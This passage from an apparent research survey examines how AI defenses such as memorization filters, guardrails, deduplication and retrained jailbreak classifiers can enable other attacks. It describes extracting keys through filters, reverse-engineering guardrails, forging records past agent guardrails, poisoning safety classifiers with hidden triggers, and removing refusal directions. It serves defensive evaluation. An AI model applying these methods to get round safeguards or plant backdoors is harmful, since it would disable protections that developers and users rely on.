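The model behaves the same way whether or not the passage is in the training data, so the attacker would learn nothing from this prompt without the filter. The filter makes the output differ between the two cases.

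If the passage appears, it can't have been in the training data. If it doesn't appear, the evidence is weaker, because the model might have written something else anyway. Let *q* be the probability that the model would write the passage if nothing blocked it. By Bayes' theorem, seeing different text multiplies the odds that the passage was in the training data by

1 / (1 − *q*).

The odds only double if *q* is 50%, but they rise a hundredfold if it is 99%, which would turn an initial probability of 1% into about 50%. Debenedetti and colleagues found ways to bring *q* close to 100%. Some products also let users switch the filter off, so an attacker can see directly what the model would have written.

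### Copilot's cutoff date and the private keys

GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, had an optional filter of this kind. Debenedetti and colleagues used it to estimate when GitHub had collected Copilot's training data. They took code added to a popular public project on different dates and checked which additions Copilot could write with the filter on. It could write all the additions made after October 2021, so the data collection probably ended then. Other OpenAI models of the time had the same cutoff. The filter also let through some older code, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single result. The code was already public, so the test exposed no secrets.

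Debenedetti and colleagues used a filter to extract private keys, the secret codes that give access to computers. They describe the keys as part of a public model's training set, but they only simulated this. They built the filter from the training data of GPT-Neo, a family of small open models, and added 1,000 keys to its list. The models had never trained on the keys. The attack reconstructed each key piece by piece, starting with only the standard text that opens private key files.

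On each of three models, ranging from 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters, the attack recovered about 90% of the keys, using between 338,000 and 376,000 queries on average. Model size hardly affected the success rate, which makes sense because only the filter contained the keys. Without the filter, no attack on these models could have recovered them, so the filter created a new attack surface. In practice, a provider might notice someone sending hundreds of thousands of similar queries.

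Short blocklists can leak with far less effort. In late 2024, people discovered that ChatGPT stopped with an error whenever it was about to write certain names. A report in the AI Incident Database traces this to a hard-coded output filter. Willison (2024) notes that many of the names belonged to people who had complained that ChatGPT defamed them. The filter stopped ChatGPT from making up more claims about them but also let strangers discover who was on the list.

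### Removing duplicate records

Models are more likely to memorize records that appear many times, so developers usually remove duplicates before training. Some methods delete every copy, and others keep one. Either way, one record can determine whether another stays in the training data.

An attacker who can add records to the training data can exploit duplicate removal to learn whether a particular person's record is in the data. If the attacker adds a near-copy of that record, the filter may delete the near-copy when the record is present and keep it when the record is absent. The attacker then only needs to find out whether the model trained on the near-copy.

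Debenedetti and colleagues tested this on image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, with 250 target images. The table shows the share of targets in the training data that each attack correctly identified while wrongly flagging at most one in 10,000 of those not in it.

| Treatment of duplicates | Ordinary attack | Best attack with added records |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 2.6% | 6.3% |
| Delete every copy | 2.7% | 98.0% |
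| Keep one of each set of exact copies | 2.7% | 40.9% |
| Keep one of each set of near-copies | 2.9% | 90.4% |

Against attackers who can add records, this is a large regression. Against those who can't, duplicate removal made almost no difference.

The low rate of false alarms makes this attack much more useful than the ones on adversarially trained models described earlier. If one person in a hundred were in the training data, about 99% of the people the attack picked out would really be in it. That matters most for sensitive data, such as the hospital discharge records that Shokri, Stronati and colleagues used as a test case in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016).

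Debenedetti and colleagues still recommend removing duplicates. Some text appears many times in web data, and leaving those copies in place would expose that text to anyone who queries the model, not just to attackers who can alter the training data.

Some defenses against poisoning have the same weakness because they also discard records that look too similar. One such defense is used in federated learning, where participants train a shared model on their own devices and send in only the resulting changes. It gives less weight to participants whose changes are too alike, since one attacker might control them all. An attacker who joined with data similar to a target's could tell with 85% accuracy whether the target was taking part, compared with 67.5% for a strong attack that didn't exploit the defense. The test was small, with five ordinary participants and ten runs.

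### Why differential privacy doesn't prevent these leaks

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect a result. Let A be a training procedure that includes some randomness, and let S and S′ be two datasets that differ in a single record. A is differentially private if, for any set of possible results O,

P[A(S) in O] ≤ e^ε × P[A(S′) in O] + δ.

A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions. If ε is 1 and δ is 0, adding or removing one person's record can make a result at most about 2.7 times as likely, so someone who sees the finished model can't become much more confident about whether that record was used.

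Differentially private training usually limits each record's influence and adds noise, but its privacy guarantee covers only the dataset that reaches the training procedure. If the developer removes duplicates first, one person's record may determine whether many other records stay, so two original datasets that differ in one record can differ in hundreds by the time training starts. If they then differ in *k* records, the limit on privacy loss rises from ε to about *k*ε.

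Debenedetti and colleagues tested this with 256 near-copies of one image. When the standard calculation gave an ε of 1, 1.5 or 3, the true value for the whole system was at least 7.5, 17 or 22, respectively. Raising ε from 1 to 7.5 increases the factor from 2.7 to about 1,800. The proof for the training method is correct but doesn't cover the filtering step before training.

Private training, which adds noise to protect the training data, can't fix the leak from a memorization filter either. The filter checks each output against the exact training text, so whether it blocks a given output doesn't depend on how much noise the developer added.

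A model can even leak data that it never trained on. *Curation Leaks* (Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when developers use a small private dataset only to choose which public data to train on. The scores given to the public data, the final selection and the trained model all revealed information about which private records were used. Attacking the trained model required adding a few records to the public data beforehand. A selection method that averages over all the private records leaked less but was still highly vulnerable when the private dataset was small, as medical datasets often are.

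### Other people's queries

Filters can also expose the people who use a model. To find a small change that fools an image classifier, an attacker may send many slightly different versions of a picture. One defense stores a fingerprint of every query and rejects new queries that closely match an earlier one. It compares queries from all users, because otherwise an attacker could avoid detection by spreading the queries across several accounts.

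As a result, anyone who already has a picture can find out whether another user recently submitted it. Debenedetti and colleagues simulated 1,000 user queries and mixed them with 1,000 pictures that no one had submitted. They used the filter's decisions to correctly classify all 2,000 as submitted or not. The model alone keeps no record of other people's queries, so the attack is possible only because of the filter.

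Some systems store a language model's answers so that people can check whether it wrote a given text. These systems can also reveal what the model told another user.

### What safety filters reveal about their rules

Filters against harmful content usually reveal their own rules rather than personal data. In *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack*, Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025) copied the guardrails of ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3 by training on the systems' visible responses. They achieved a rule-matching rate above 0.92 for less than $85 in fees. An attacker could study such a copy without the provider noticing.

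Outsiders may also be able to tell which part of a system blocked their request. According to *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), Hackett and Garraghan used signals such as response time and wording to distinguish a filter's block from the model's own refusal almost perfectly. They first had to study each system's typical behavior.

A guardrail that explains its decisions can reveal even more. *FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026) studies guardrails that check an AI agent's actions before the agent carries them out. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to update a rent payment to match a landlord's notice, but an attacker has added an instruction to pay a different account. If the guardrail explains that a new recipient must appear in two transaction records, the attacker can forge the second record. The guardrail could instead explain that the user asked to change only the amount, which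 lets the agent correct the payment without giving the attacker anything to forge.

The researchers measured this with an attacker that could read every message and adapt:

| Guardrail | Attack success | User's task completed during the attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 73.8% |
| Fixed message | 30.3% | 58.6% |
| Explanation | 39.3% | 60.1% |
| Explanation, after training against attackers | 31.1% | 68.4% |

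Even the guardrail that gave untrained explanations was much better than no guardrail, but its explanations helped attackers more than users. The explanations attackers read may not account for all of the nine-point increase in attack success. Success also rose slightly, from 1.2% to 2.7%, in a test where the attacker couldn't read the messages, so asking for explanations may also have changed what the guardrail blocked.

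### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is for filters to reveal less, but then users' tasks fail more often. Man and colleagues used a stronger model as the guardrail and compared a fixed message with explanations the guardrail had learned to write. Users' tasks succeeded 60.1% of the time with the fixed message and 86.1% with the explanations, while attack success stayed at about 22%. Filters therefore don't always have to withhold explanations, but this solution relies on a secure record of what the user asked for.

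A vague message can also fail to hide the filter's decision. *Exploring Memorization and Copyright Violation in Frontier LLMs* (2024) found signs that OpenAI blocks some copyrighted text and that the block shows in the response's timing and length. To hide the block, a provider would have to make blocked and ordinary answers look alike, perhaps by delaying all of them.

Another option is to build the filter only from public data. GitHub (2023) introduced a version of Copilot's filter, called *code referencing*, that compares suggestions with public code and shows users the matches. According to its documentation, the comparison excludes private code. A match therefore reveals only that some code is public, which anyone could check. However, this approach can't stop a model from repeating private training data, because the filter has no copy of it.

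Query filters could stop the leak by keeping each user's history separate, but attackers could then get around them by using several accounts. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that a filter could instead wait for a random number of similar queries before it reacts. They haven't tested this, and it would give attackers some extra tries. Randomness is less promising for duplicate removal. Their attack still worked when the attacker's guess at the similarity threshold was off by 2%, so small random changes to the threshold wouldn't help.

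The most thorough remedy is to calculate the privacy guarantee for the whole system. *Provable Privacy with Non-Private Pre-Processing* (Hu, Sanyal and Schölkopf, 2024) describes several ways to do this. A developer can assume that one record might affect all the others, but the guarantee is then very weak. Using only public data to prepare the training set avoids the problem if good public data exists. Making the preparation itself differentially private is harder to get right and can require more resources than private training.

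Hu and colleagues' method keeps the ordinary data preparation and adds the privacy loss it causes to the total. This added loss depends on how many records one person's data can affect, and by how much. When the number of affected records is small, the privacy guarantee gets only slightly weaker. But an attacker can make that number large by planting hundreds of near-copies, so developers can't assume it will stay small. Private selection also reduced the leaks that Wahdany and colleagues found, though they leave a full study of how it affects the model's usefulness to future work.

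### Poisoning a safeguard that learns

Jailbreaks change quickly, so some developers keep retraining their safety classifiers on new attacks. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, in use at the security company Sangfor since April 2026. It adapts to a new threat in 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 hours by hand.

This speed gives attackers a way to influence the classifier. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) studied Rapid Response, a method Anthropic uses as part of its safeguards. When a new jailbreak gets past the classifier, a language model writes variations of it, and the developer trains the classifier on them. The researchers showed that specially written jailbreaks can corrupt these variations. Eighteen such jailbreaks were enough to poison about 1% of a training set of 6,000 examples.

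One way the poisoned classifier could fail is by blocking harmless requests on a chosen subject, which attackers could use to deny service. Across five targeted subjects, it wrongly flagged 77.8% of harmless questions on average, but only 4.7% of questions on other subjects, so the developer might not notice.

The poisoned classifier could also miss harmful requests that contained a hidden trigger. In one test, it missed 87% of them, compared with 6% without poisoning. With two other triggers, it missed 98%. For an attacker who has the trigger, this is much like having no classifier at all, while the developer believes the classifier works.

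Huang and colleagues ran these tests on their own copy of the method, not on a company's live system. Their reported false alarm rates for harmless requests in general are also inconsistent, at up to 88% with 1% poisoning in one place and 39% to 50% with 5% poisoning in another.

The problem extends beyond classifiers. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Hypnosis* that one ordinary user's upvotes and downvotes could add false facts to a model that trains on user feedback, or make it write less secure code for all users.

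A second language model can help by screening the submitted jailbreaks. In one test, it missed 10.3% of the poisoned ones and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the others. At that miss rate, an attacker would have to submit about 175 poisoned jailbreaks to get 18 through. Writing the variations with a model trained to ignore planted instructions worked even better, cutting false alarms on legal questions from 98% to zero. But both tests used fixed attacks, and Huang and colleagues expect adaptive attackers to do better.

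Sangfor also has people confirm each new threat before retraining, and human work takes about two hours per threat. This should make poisoning harder, but reviewers would have to look for more than harmful content. The poisoned submissions in Huang and colleagues' tests also worked as jailbreaks, so reviewers who checked only whether the attack was real would approve them.

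## Why does blocking one attack help another?

No single cause explains every case. A defense can make a model memorize more of its training data, disturb neurons that also affect other risks, or concentrate a safety behavior so that it's easier to remove. It can also give attackers a signal that depends on a secret, or produce a response that is safe in one setting and harmful in another. These last two explanations have the best support, because researchers can trace each step. The evidence for the first three comes mostly from image classifiers and small language models, and the ordinary side effects of further training may account for part of the damage.

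### Memorization and overfitting

Duddu and colleagues suggest that many side effects come from overfitting and memorization. A model overfits when it does better on its training data than on new data. Memorization concerns a single record:

memorization = P(correct label, trained with the record) − P(correct label, trained without it).

Suppose a classifier labels an unusual photo correctly 95% of the time if it trained on that photo and 30% of the time if it didn't. The photo's memorization score is the difference, 0.65.

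The framework lists eight factors that influence overfitting or memorization. For each one, Duddu and colleagues record whether it rises or falls as a defense becomes more effective, and whether it rises or falls with a given risk. If the two move in the same direction, the factor suggests that the defense raises the risk. If they move in opposite directions, it suggests that the defense lowers the risk. Adversarial training and membership inference share six factors:

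| Factor | As adversarial training improves | As membership inference gets easier | Suggested effect on the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between outputs on training data and new data | Rises | Rises | Higher |
| Model size | Rises | Rises | Higher |
| Amount of training data | Rises | Falls | Lower |
| Number of rare examples | Falls | Rises | Lower |
| Reliance on stable features | Rises | Falls | Lower |
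| Distance of training data from the boundary between classes | Rises | Falls | Lower |

Experiments usually find that adversarial training makes membership inference easier, so four of the six factors give the wrong prediction. Duddu and colleagues settle such conflicts by judging which factor matters most to the attack. Membership inference exploits differences in outputs, so they give priority to the factor covering those differences, which gives the right prediction. But researchers who already know the result can easily pick the factor that fits it.

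The framework helps explain several known side effects. Removing unusual records from the training data can protect against poisoning, but the retrained model then memorizes other records, which become easier to identify. Differential privacy makes membership inference harder, but it can also leave training records closer to the boundary between classes, which makes the classifier easier to fool. Training a classifier to treat groups equally can make it memorize records from minority groups, which exposes people in those groups to membership inference.

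Duddu and colleagues also predicted two interactions that nobody had studied, then tested them on census data. They expected that training a model to treat groups equally would make it harder to reconstruct people's records from its predictions, because the predictions would differ less between groups. With ten attributes per person, the attacker's reconstruction error rose from 0.85 to 0.95. With 20 or 30 attributes, the error hardly changed, as they had also predicted. But the fairer model was less accurate (78.0% against 84.4% with ten attributes), which might account for some of the increase in error.

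The other prediction was that explaining a model's decisions would reveal the makeup of its training data. The attacker saw only the explanations and had to tell whether women made up 50% or 10% of the training records. For the largest model, the attacker was right 70% to 74% of the time, depending on the type of explanation, compared with 50% for guessing. Larger models leaked more, as expected. The framework also implied that using more attributes would reduce the leak. With one type of explanation, the attacker's accuracy did fall from 81% with 15 attributes to 50% with 35, but it was 70% in the test that used all 42.

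This second experiment shows that explanations leak information. Its only baseline was guessing, so it doesn't show that explanations tell an attacker more than the predictions alone would. Duddu and colleagues chose these two interactions because they already had convenient code for them, and they acknowledge that their framework shows correlation, not causation.

The researchers built the framework for classifiers but expect it can extend to generative models, where memorization appears as copied training data. If it does, it might explain why some defenses make email addresses easier to extract. It can't explain why activation steering makes jailbreaks more effective, because steering doesn't retrain the model.

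If memorization is the cause, the extra privacy risk should shrink when a defended model behaves more similarly on its training data and new data. The results for certified defenses on Fashion-MNIST match this prediction, since those models fitted their training data poorly and also revealed less about it.

### Shared neurons

Two risks may depend on some of the same neurons. If raising a neuron's activity makes a model less biased but also more likely to reveal private information, a defense that reduces bias by raising that activity will weaken privacy.

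Meng and colleagues looked for such neurons in seven of their cases. The defense had clearly raised another risk in four cases, raised one slightly in a fifth, and lowered one in the other two. They measured each risk by the probability of a telltale word, such as "Sure" in reply to a harmful request. For each risk, they selected the 0.3% to 2.2% of neurons that most influenced that probability, then checked which neurons appeared on both lists. They then raised and lowered the activity of each shared neuron. In every case, 30 to 185 of these neurons pushed the two risks in opposite directions.

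To test whether these neurons mattered, the researchers restored their activity in the defended model to its level before the defense. In the five cases where a risk had risen, this reversed 21.5% to 94.8% of the increase in the telltale word's probability. In the four clearest cases, restoring random neurons from the same layers reversed less than 1%. This is good evidence that the selected neurons contribute to the effect.

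Meng and colleagues then repeated the defense training while keeping the weights attached to these neurons fixed. This time they measured the risk with the original test questions. The share of the increase that freezing offsets is

(score with the defense − score with frozen neurons) / (score with the defense − score before).

| Model and defense | Risk that rose | Before | With the defense | With frozen neurons | Increase offset |
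|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, Unbias | Privacy judgment | 0.321 | 0.436 | 0.396 | 35.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, NPO | Misuse | 0.371 | 0.502 | 0.419 | 63.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Unbias | Privacy judgment | 0.297 | 0.355 | 0.310 | 78.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B, Unbias | Privacy judgment | 0.319 | 0.377 | 0.262 | 196.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, NPO | Bias recognition | 0.590 | 0.599 | 0.590 | 100.0% |

The frozen versions still met the original target for the risk the defense was meant to reduce, and they scored slightly higher than the unfrozen ones on a test of general knowledge. Freezing only 52 to 165 neurons is an easy fix if it works more widely.

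This is still only partial evidence of cause. Meng and colleagues restored random neurons as a control but report no such control for freezing, so freezing any similar set of neurons might also have helped. Gemma's risk fell well below its original level, so freezing must have done more than prevent the damage, which makes this possibility more plausible. The 100% figure is also less impressive than it sounds, because it describes the reversal of a rise of only 0.009.

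The presence of these neurons doesn't predict what a defense will do, either. The other risk fell in the case with the most of them, 185. On Llama-3.1-8B, one defense raised the affected score by 19.6% and another raised it by 1.5%, but the analysis found 82 of these neurons for each. The effect seems to depend on how the defense changes the neurons' activity, which researchers can measure only after training. None of the five frozen cases involved email extraction or a jailbreak, so nobody knows whether the same mechanism helps real attackers.

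### Concentrated safety behavior

A defense might also concentrate a safety behavior in a compact form that is easier to remove. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which deleting 3% of a model's weights, chosen for their role in safety, made its safety behavior collapse. Deleting a similar share of other weights left its abilities intact.

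Labunets offers a reason why refusals become concentrated. When a model trains on a refusal that begins with the word *r*, the training pushes its final internal state in the direction

*w*ᵣ − Σ *p*ₖ*w*ₖ,

where *w*ₖ is the list of numbers the model uses to score word *k* as the next word, and *p*ₖ is the probability it currently gives that word. If every refusal starts with the same word, *w*ᵣ is the same in every example, so the pushes tend to line up. In experiments on a small OLMo 2 model, more varied openings spread the refusals out and made them harder to remove.

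However, Labunets's comparison of released OLMo 2 versions doesn't fully fit this explanation. The version from the first stage of refusal training and the three later versions each refused nearly all of 60 harmful requests. Removing the refusal direction affected the earliest version much less than the later ones, so later training seems to have made refusals easier to remove. But the measure of concentration was about the same in all four versions, so something else must explain the difference. The versions also differed in their training data and methods.

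This weakness is common. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), removing a model's own refusal direction doubled its vulnerability to plain harmful requests in all twelve models tested. But this attack removes a protection that the developer added, so it does not show that concentration causes a regression. To show that, researchers would need to find a defense that concentrates refusals further and leaves the model easier to attack than before. Latent adversarial training is the closest candidate, but the increase in vulnerability that Abbas and colleagues measured could be due to chance.

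### Signals that depend on a secret

Some defenses leak the information they protect because their behavior depends on it. A filter that blocks passages from the training data reveals which passages are in that data. Comparing a model's answers before and after a record is deleted can also reveal information about that record, because the change in the answers depends on it.

Explaining a model's decisions can have the same effect. Companies may provide explanations so that people can check a decision for bias, and some methods explain a decision by showing the training records that most influenced it. Duddu and colleagues point out that these explanations can give an attacker complete records, and that unusual records are the most exposed.

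This explanation is easy to test. If it is right, a defense that behaves the same way whatever the secret is can't reveal the secret, however much the model has memorized. The private-key experiment supports the explanation because the models had never trained on the keys, which were only in the filter's list. The explanation doesn't extend to jailbreaks of steered models, where the attacker gains compliance rather than hidden information.

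### Safe responses in the wrong setting

A refusal is usually harmless in a chat window, but the makers of the Hades malware could exploit one in a security scanner that treats a missing answer as a clean result. The rest of the system determines whether the same refusal helps an attacker.

If this explanation is right, changing the system, for example by sending refused files to an effective second check, will remove the weakness even if the model stays the same. The over-refusal rate alone can't show whether a product is at risk, because a rate that is only a nuisance in one product may be a security vulnerability in another.

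Defenses don't always make models refuse more. In CrossRiskEval's controlled set, bias and privacy defenses raised over-refusal in six comparisons and lowered it in the other six. CrossRiskEval doesn't score over-refusal for safety defenses, which are the most likely to cause it.

### Does any further training do the same damage?

Many defenses retrain the model, and retraining for any purpose can weaken refusals. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) credits Qi and colleagues (2023), among others, with showing that even retraining on harmless examples can do this. It lists several proposed reasons. Safety training may mainly affect the first few words of an answer, or depend on a small share of the weights. Further training may also pull the model back toward its original behavior, and the damage may depend on how similar the new data is to the safety data.

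*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how severe the damage can be. The researchers trained two open models on ordinary, harmless instructions, then counted how often the models complied with harmful requests. They had first trained some versions on 256 or about 10,000 extra examples of refusals. LoRA is a common method that trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed.

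| Model | Before | 100 examples, all weights | 100 examples, LoRA | 5,000 examples, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| With 256 extra refusals | 0.0% | 85.7% | 24.5% | 58.8% |
| With 10,000 extra refusals | 0.0% | 59.6% | 11.0% | 31.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.3% | 63.6% | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| With 256 extra refusals | 0.0% | 72.4% | 0.1% | 21.2% |
| With 10,000 extra refusals | 0.0% | 67.5% | 2.5% | 16.7% |

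The type of training matters. With LoRA, 100 examples did no measurable harm to either standard model, while updating all the weights removed most of their refusals. Updating all the weights also damaged Llama's general ability, cutting its score on a general knowledge test from 68.6% to 55.0%.

The table also contains some evidence that a small amount of extra safety training makes refusals more fragile. When Guo and colleagues updated all the weights, the models with 256 extra refusals ended up less safe than the standard models by 4 to 10 percentage points in all four comparisons, which covered two sets of harmless instructions. With about 10,000 extra refusals, the models ended up safer than the standard ones in three of the four. This evidence is limited because each figure averages only two training runs.

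The models could still recognize harmful requests after training on harmless examples. Guo and colleagues copied the last layer's internal state from the model before that training into the model after it, which restored 97% of its earlier preference for refusing over complying. Training on ten safety examples also brought compliance back to zero after training on 100 harmless examples had raised it.

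General training damage could therefore explain why some bias and privacy defenses make a model comply with more harmful requests. The math controls suggest that it isn't the whole explanation, since the defense did more harm than training on math problems in all four cases. But training on general instructions did far more damage than the math training, though Guo and colleagues tested it in a different setup. Comparing a defense only with math training may therefore underestimate how much harm ordinary training can do.

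The effect could also be due to chance. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* compares models that differ in their random seed, and as its title indicates, such models can have different weaknesses. When researchers train a defense only once, as in the test where persuasion training made AutoDAN more effective on one Qwen model, a different seed might give a different result.

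Neither explanation covers every case. Filters and steering vectors don't retrain the model, and the image classifiers that leaked more data after adversarial training had no refusal behavior to weaken.

### Is the trade-off unavoidable?

Several theorems set limits on defenses, but none of them shows that blocking one attack must make another more effective.

Springer and colleagues prove that harmless fine-tuning must damage a safety behavior under three conditions. The behavior has to depend strongly on a few directions in the model's weights. The new training must at first barely move the weights in those directions, and its path must then curve toward them. Let λ measure how sensitive the behavior is to movement in these directions and γ how strongly the path curves. After training time *t*, the movement grows at least in proportion to γ*t*², and the damage grows at least with λ times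 the square of the movement. Early in training, the damage therefore grows at least in proportion to

λ(γ*t*²)² = λγ²*t*⁴.

If this lower bound describes the actual growth, doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16. This could explain why safety sometimes seems to collapse suddenly. But the result concerns fine-tuning in general, not a trade-off between attacks. The main version of the proof also assumes that the model starts perfectly aligned, so any change in its safety behavior counts as damage. That version therefore can't describe a defense that improves a second safety behavior.

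A different theorem, from *The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026), concerns defenses that rewrite prompts before they reach the model. It assumes that the defense leaves safe prompts unchanged and rewrites similar prompts in similar ways. Suppose a prompt is safe if its harm score is below a threshold τ, and a gradual path leads from a safe prompt to an unsafe one. The defense leaves every prompt on the safe part of the path unchanged, and because its rewrites can't change abruptly, it must also leave the prompt at the edge unchanged. That prompt's score is exactly τ, so it reaches the model without becoming safe. If the harm score rises steeply enough beyond the edge, a whole region of unsafe prompts will also reach the model without becoming safe.

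The proof is correct, and the researchers checked it by computer. It shows that such a defense leaves gaps, but not that the defense makes any attack work better. It also doesn't cover filters that block a prompt outright, changes to the model's training, or checks on the model's output.

Two other results come closer to a real trade-off. Tramèr and Boneh proved a trade-off between resisting two kinds of attack, but only for data with a particular structure. Duddu and colleagues cite work showing that a model can't fully achieve both group fairness and differential privacy. That result concerns two goals rather than two attacks, and developers can still compromise between them by accepting lower accuracy.

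Defenses sometimes reduce other risks too, which is strong evidence against a universal trade-off. In CrossRiskEval, another risk fell significantly in 45 of 166 comparisons. The best example is DPO on Llama-3.1-8B, which was meant to improve safety and also lowered all six privacy and bias scores. Email extraction fell by 12.7% in relative terms, and the model's general knowledge score stayed the same. Some of these reductions may have come from the model refusing more, which the test didn't measure for safety defenses.

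The proposed causes must also explain these improvements. The memorization framework allows for them, and Duddu and colleagues predicted one before measuring it. Shared neurons can push two risks in the same direction or in opposite directions. In the two cases where another risk fell, restoring such neurons reversed 27.5% and 37.7% of the improvement. Random neurons reversed only 9.0% in the first case, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. An explanation that allows for both outcomes is useful only if it can predict which one will occur, and the neuron analysis hasn't yet done that for a new defense.

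A single case may have more than one cause. For each cause, the table gives an example and a result that would be strong evidence against that explanation.

| Proposed cause | Example | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Memorization and overfitting | Adversarial training makes CIFAR-10 classifiers reveal more about their training images | The extra leak remains after the model treats training images and new images alike |
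| Shared neurons | NPO makes Llama-3.2-1B comply with more harmful requests | Freezing the same number of random neurons prevents as much of the increase |
| Concentrated safety behavior | Refusals with identical openings are easier to remove from a small OLMo 2 model | Spreading refusals out, with nothing else changed, makes them no harder to remove |
| Signals that depend on a secret | A memorization filter reveals private keys on its list | Attackers still recover the keys when the filter's behavior no longer depends on them |
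| Safe responses in the wrong setting | Hades uses text about weapons to trigger refusals in malware scanners | The text helps just as much when scanners send every refused file to an equally good second check |
| General damage from further training | A bias defense makes Gemma-2-2B comply with more harmful requests | Equal amounts of training on many kinds of harmless data leave compliance unchanged |

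## How can an evaluation find the trade-off before release?

An evaluation can find the trade-off by attacking the model with and without the defense, using both the attacks the defense was built to stop and others. But a test of a few dozen prompts will usually miss a modest rise in attack success, and an old list of attacks can make almost any defense look good. AI companies already publish some comparisons with safeguards on and off, but the clearest of these cover attacks that the safeguards target.

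### The procedure

1. Save a copy of the model from just before the defense. For a filter or a steering vector, an off switch is enough.
2. List the possible attacks by the attacker's access and aim, including attacks outside the defense's threat model.
3. Have someone else choose some of the attack classes and hide them from the defense's designers until the defense is finished.
4. For each class, decide the largest acceptable increase and the number of prompts before seeing any results.
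5. Run every attack on the saved copy and the defended model, with the same requests, number of tries and judge.
6. Give another copy the same amount of harmless fine-tuning, and attack that as well.
7. Repeat the tests on the complete product, and count refusals separately from successes and failures.

A grid helps with the second step, because a developer who thinks mainly about jailbreaks can easily forget the other cells. This grid uses attacks described earlier and prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page or document that the model will read.

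| Attacker's access | Harmful behavior | Private information | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | Jailbreaks, in one message or several | Data extraction, membership inference | Flooding reviewers with prompts that trigger refusals |
| Content the model reads | Prompt injection | Planted instructions to send data out | Planted text that triggers refusals |
| Training data | Backdoors | Near-copies that reveal whether a record is present | Poisoned safeguards that block a harmless subject |
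| Deletion requests | Activating a weak backdoor | Comparing answers before and after | Damaging unrelated knowledge |
| Weights | Further training, removing refusals | Membership inference using internal states | Little use, since attackers can only disrupt their own copy |

The developer should also list any secret the defense depends on, such as a blocklist. The baseline for an attack on that secret is what an attacker could guess.

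The comparison with the saved copy matters most for a release decision because it shows how much attackers gain. The fine-tuned control matters more when the developer is looking for a fix, since it shows whether the defense itself caused the problem. The developer may need more than one control because some kinds of harmless training damage refusals far more than others.

Counting refusals separately matters most when other software acts on the model's answer. Suppose a model checks 100 forged invoices. Before a defense is added, it catches 90 and misses 10. Afterwards, it catches 60, misses 5 and refuses to judge the other 35. If the payment software treats a refusal as approval, it now pays 40 forged invoices instead of 10, but a tester who counts only misses would see a drop from 10 to 5. As with malware scanners that refuse, only a test of the whole system would reveal the extra payments.

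For some products, an evaluation also needs to record which model answered. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Fable 5's safeguards pass queries on some topics to a different model, Claude Opus 4.8. A tester who sees only the answer might credit or blame the wrong model.

### How many prompts?

Suppose an attack succeeds at a rate of *p*₁ without the defense and *p*₂ with it. If each version gets its own set of independent prompts, the number needed per version is about

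*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

Here *z*₁ sets the risk of a false alarm, and is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level. The chance of detecting a real increase, called the power, depends on *z*₂, which is 0.84 for a power of 80%. For a rise from 10% to 15%, the formula gives

*n* = 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.1275) / 0.05² ≈ 680.

With 100 prompts per version, which is more than some jailbreak studies use, the test would detect this rise less than 20% of the time. Detecting a smaller rise takes many more prompts, about 2,500 per version for a rise from 10% to 12.5%.

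Testing more attack classes raises the chance of a false alarm. If a defense has no effect on 20 unrelated classes, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each class is tested at the 0.25% level. That raises *z*₁ to 3.02 and the number of prompts to about 1,300 per class for each version. Testing all 20 classes then takes about 52,000 attempts on two versions, or 78,000 with a control.

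These numbers assume that the prompts are independent, and rewording the same request ten times doesn't produce ten independent prompts. If each request has *m* variants whose results have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of prompts is the actual number divided by

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

With 68 requests, ten variants of each and a correlation of 0.3, 680 prompts are worth only about 184.

VentureBeat reported figures from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's published report on the model's abilities and safety. When the model operated a computer through a graphical interface without safeguards, a single prompt injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If every attempt had the same independent chance, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 86% of the time. The actual figure after 200 attempts was 78.6%, so some scenarios must have been far harder to attack than others.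 An evaluator who repeated attempts on only a few scenarios would therefore learn little about the rest.

Testing with more prompts also can't make up for too few training runs. In one of the poisoning tests by Waheed and colleagues, five runs that differed only in their random seed had attack success rates ranging from 2.1% to 33.9%. A developer releasing a particular model mainly needs to know how vulnerable that model is, but anyone claiming that the defense generally raises or lowers a risk has to repeat the training with several seeds.

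### What pairing saves

Running the same prompts on both versions usually reduces the number needed. Some prompts work on both versions and others on neither, so only the prompts with different results provide evidence of a change. Let *b* be the share that works only on the defended model and *c* the share that works only on the undefended one. The number of prompts needed is about

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²] / (*b* − *c*)².

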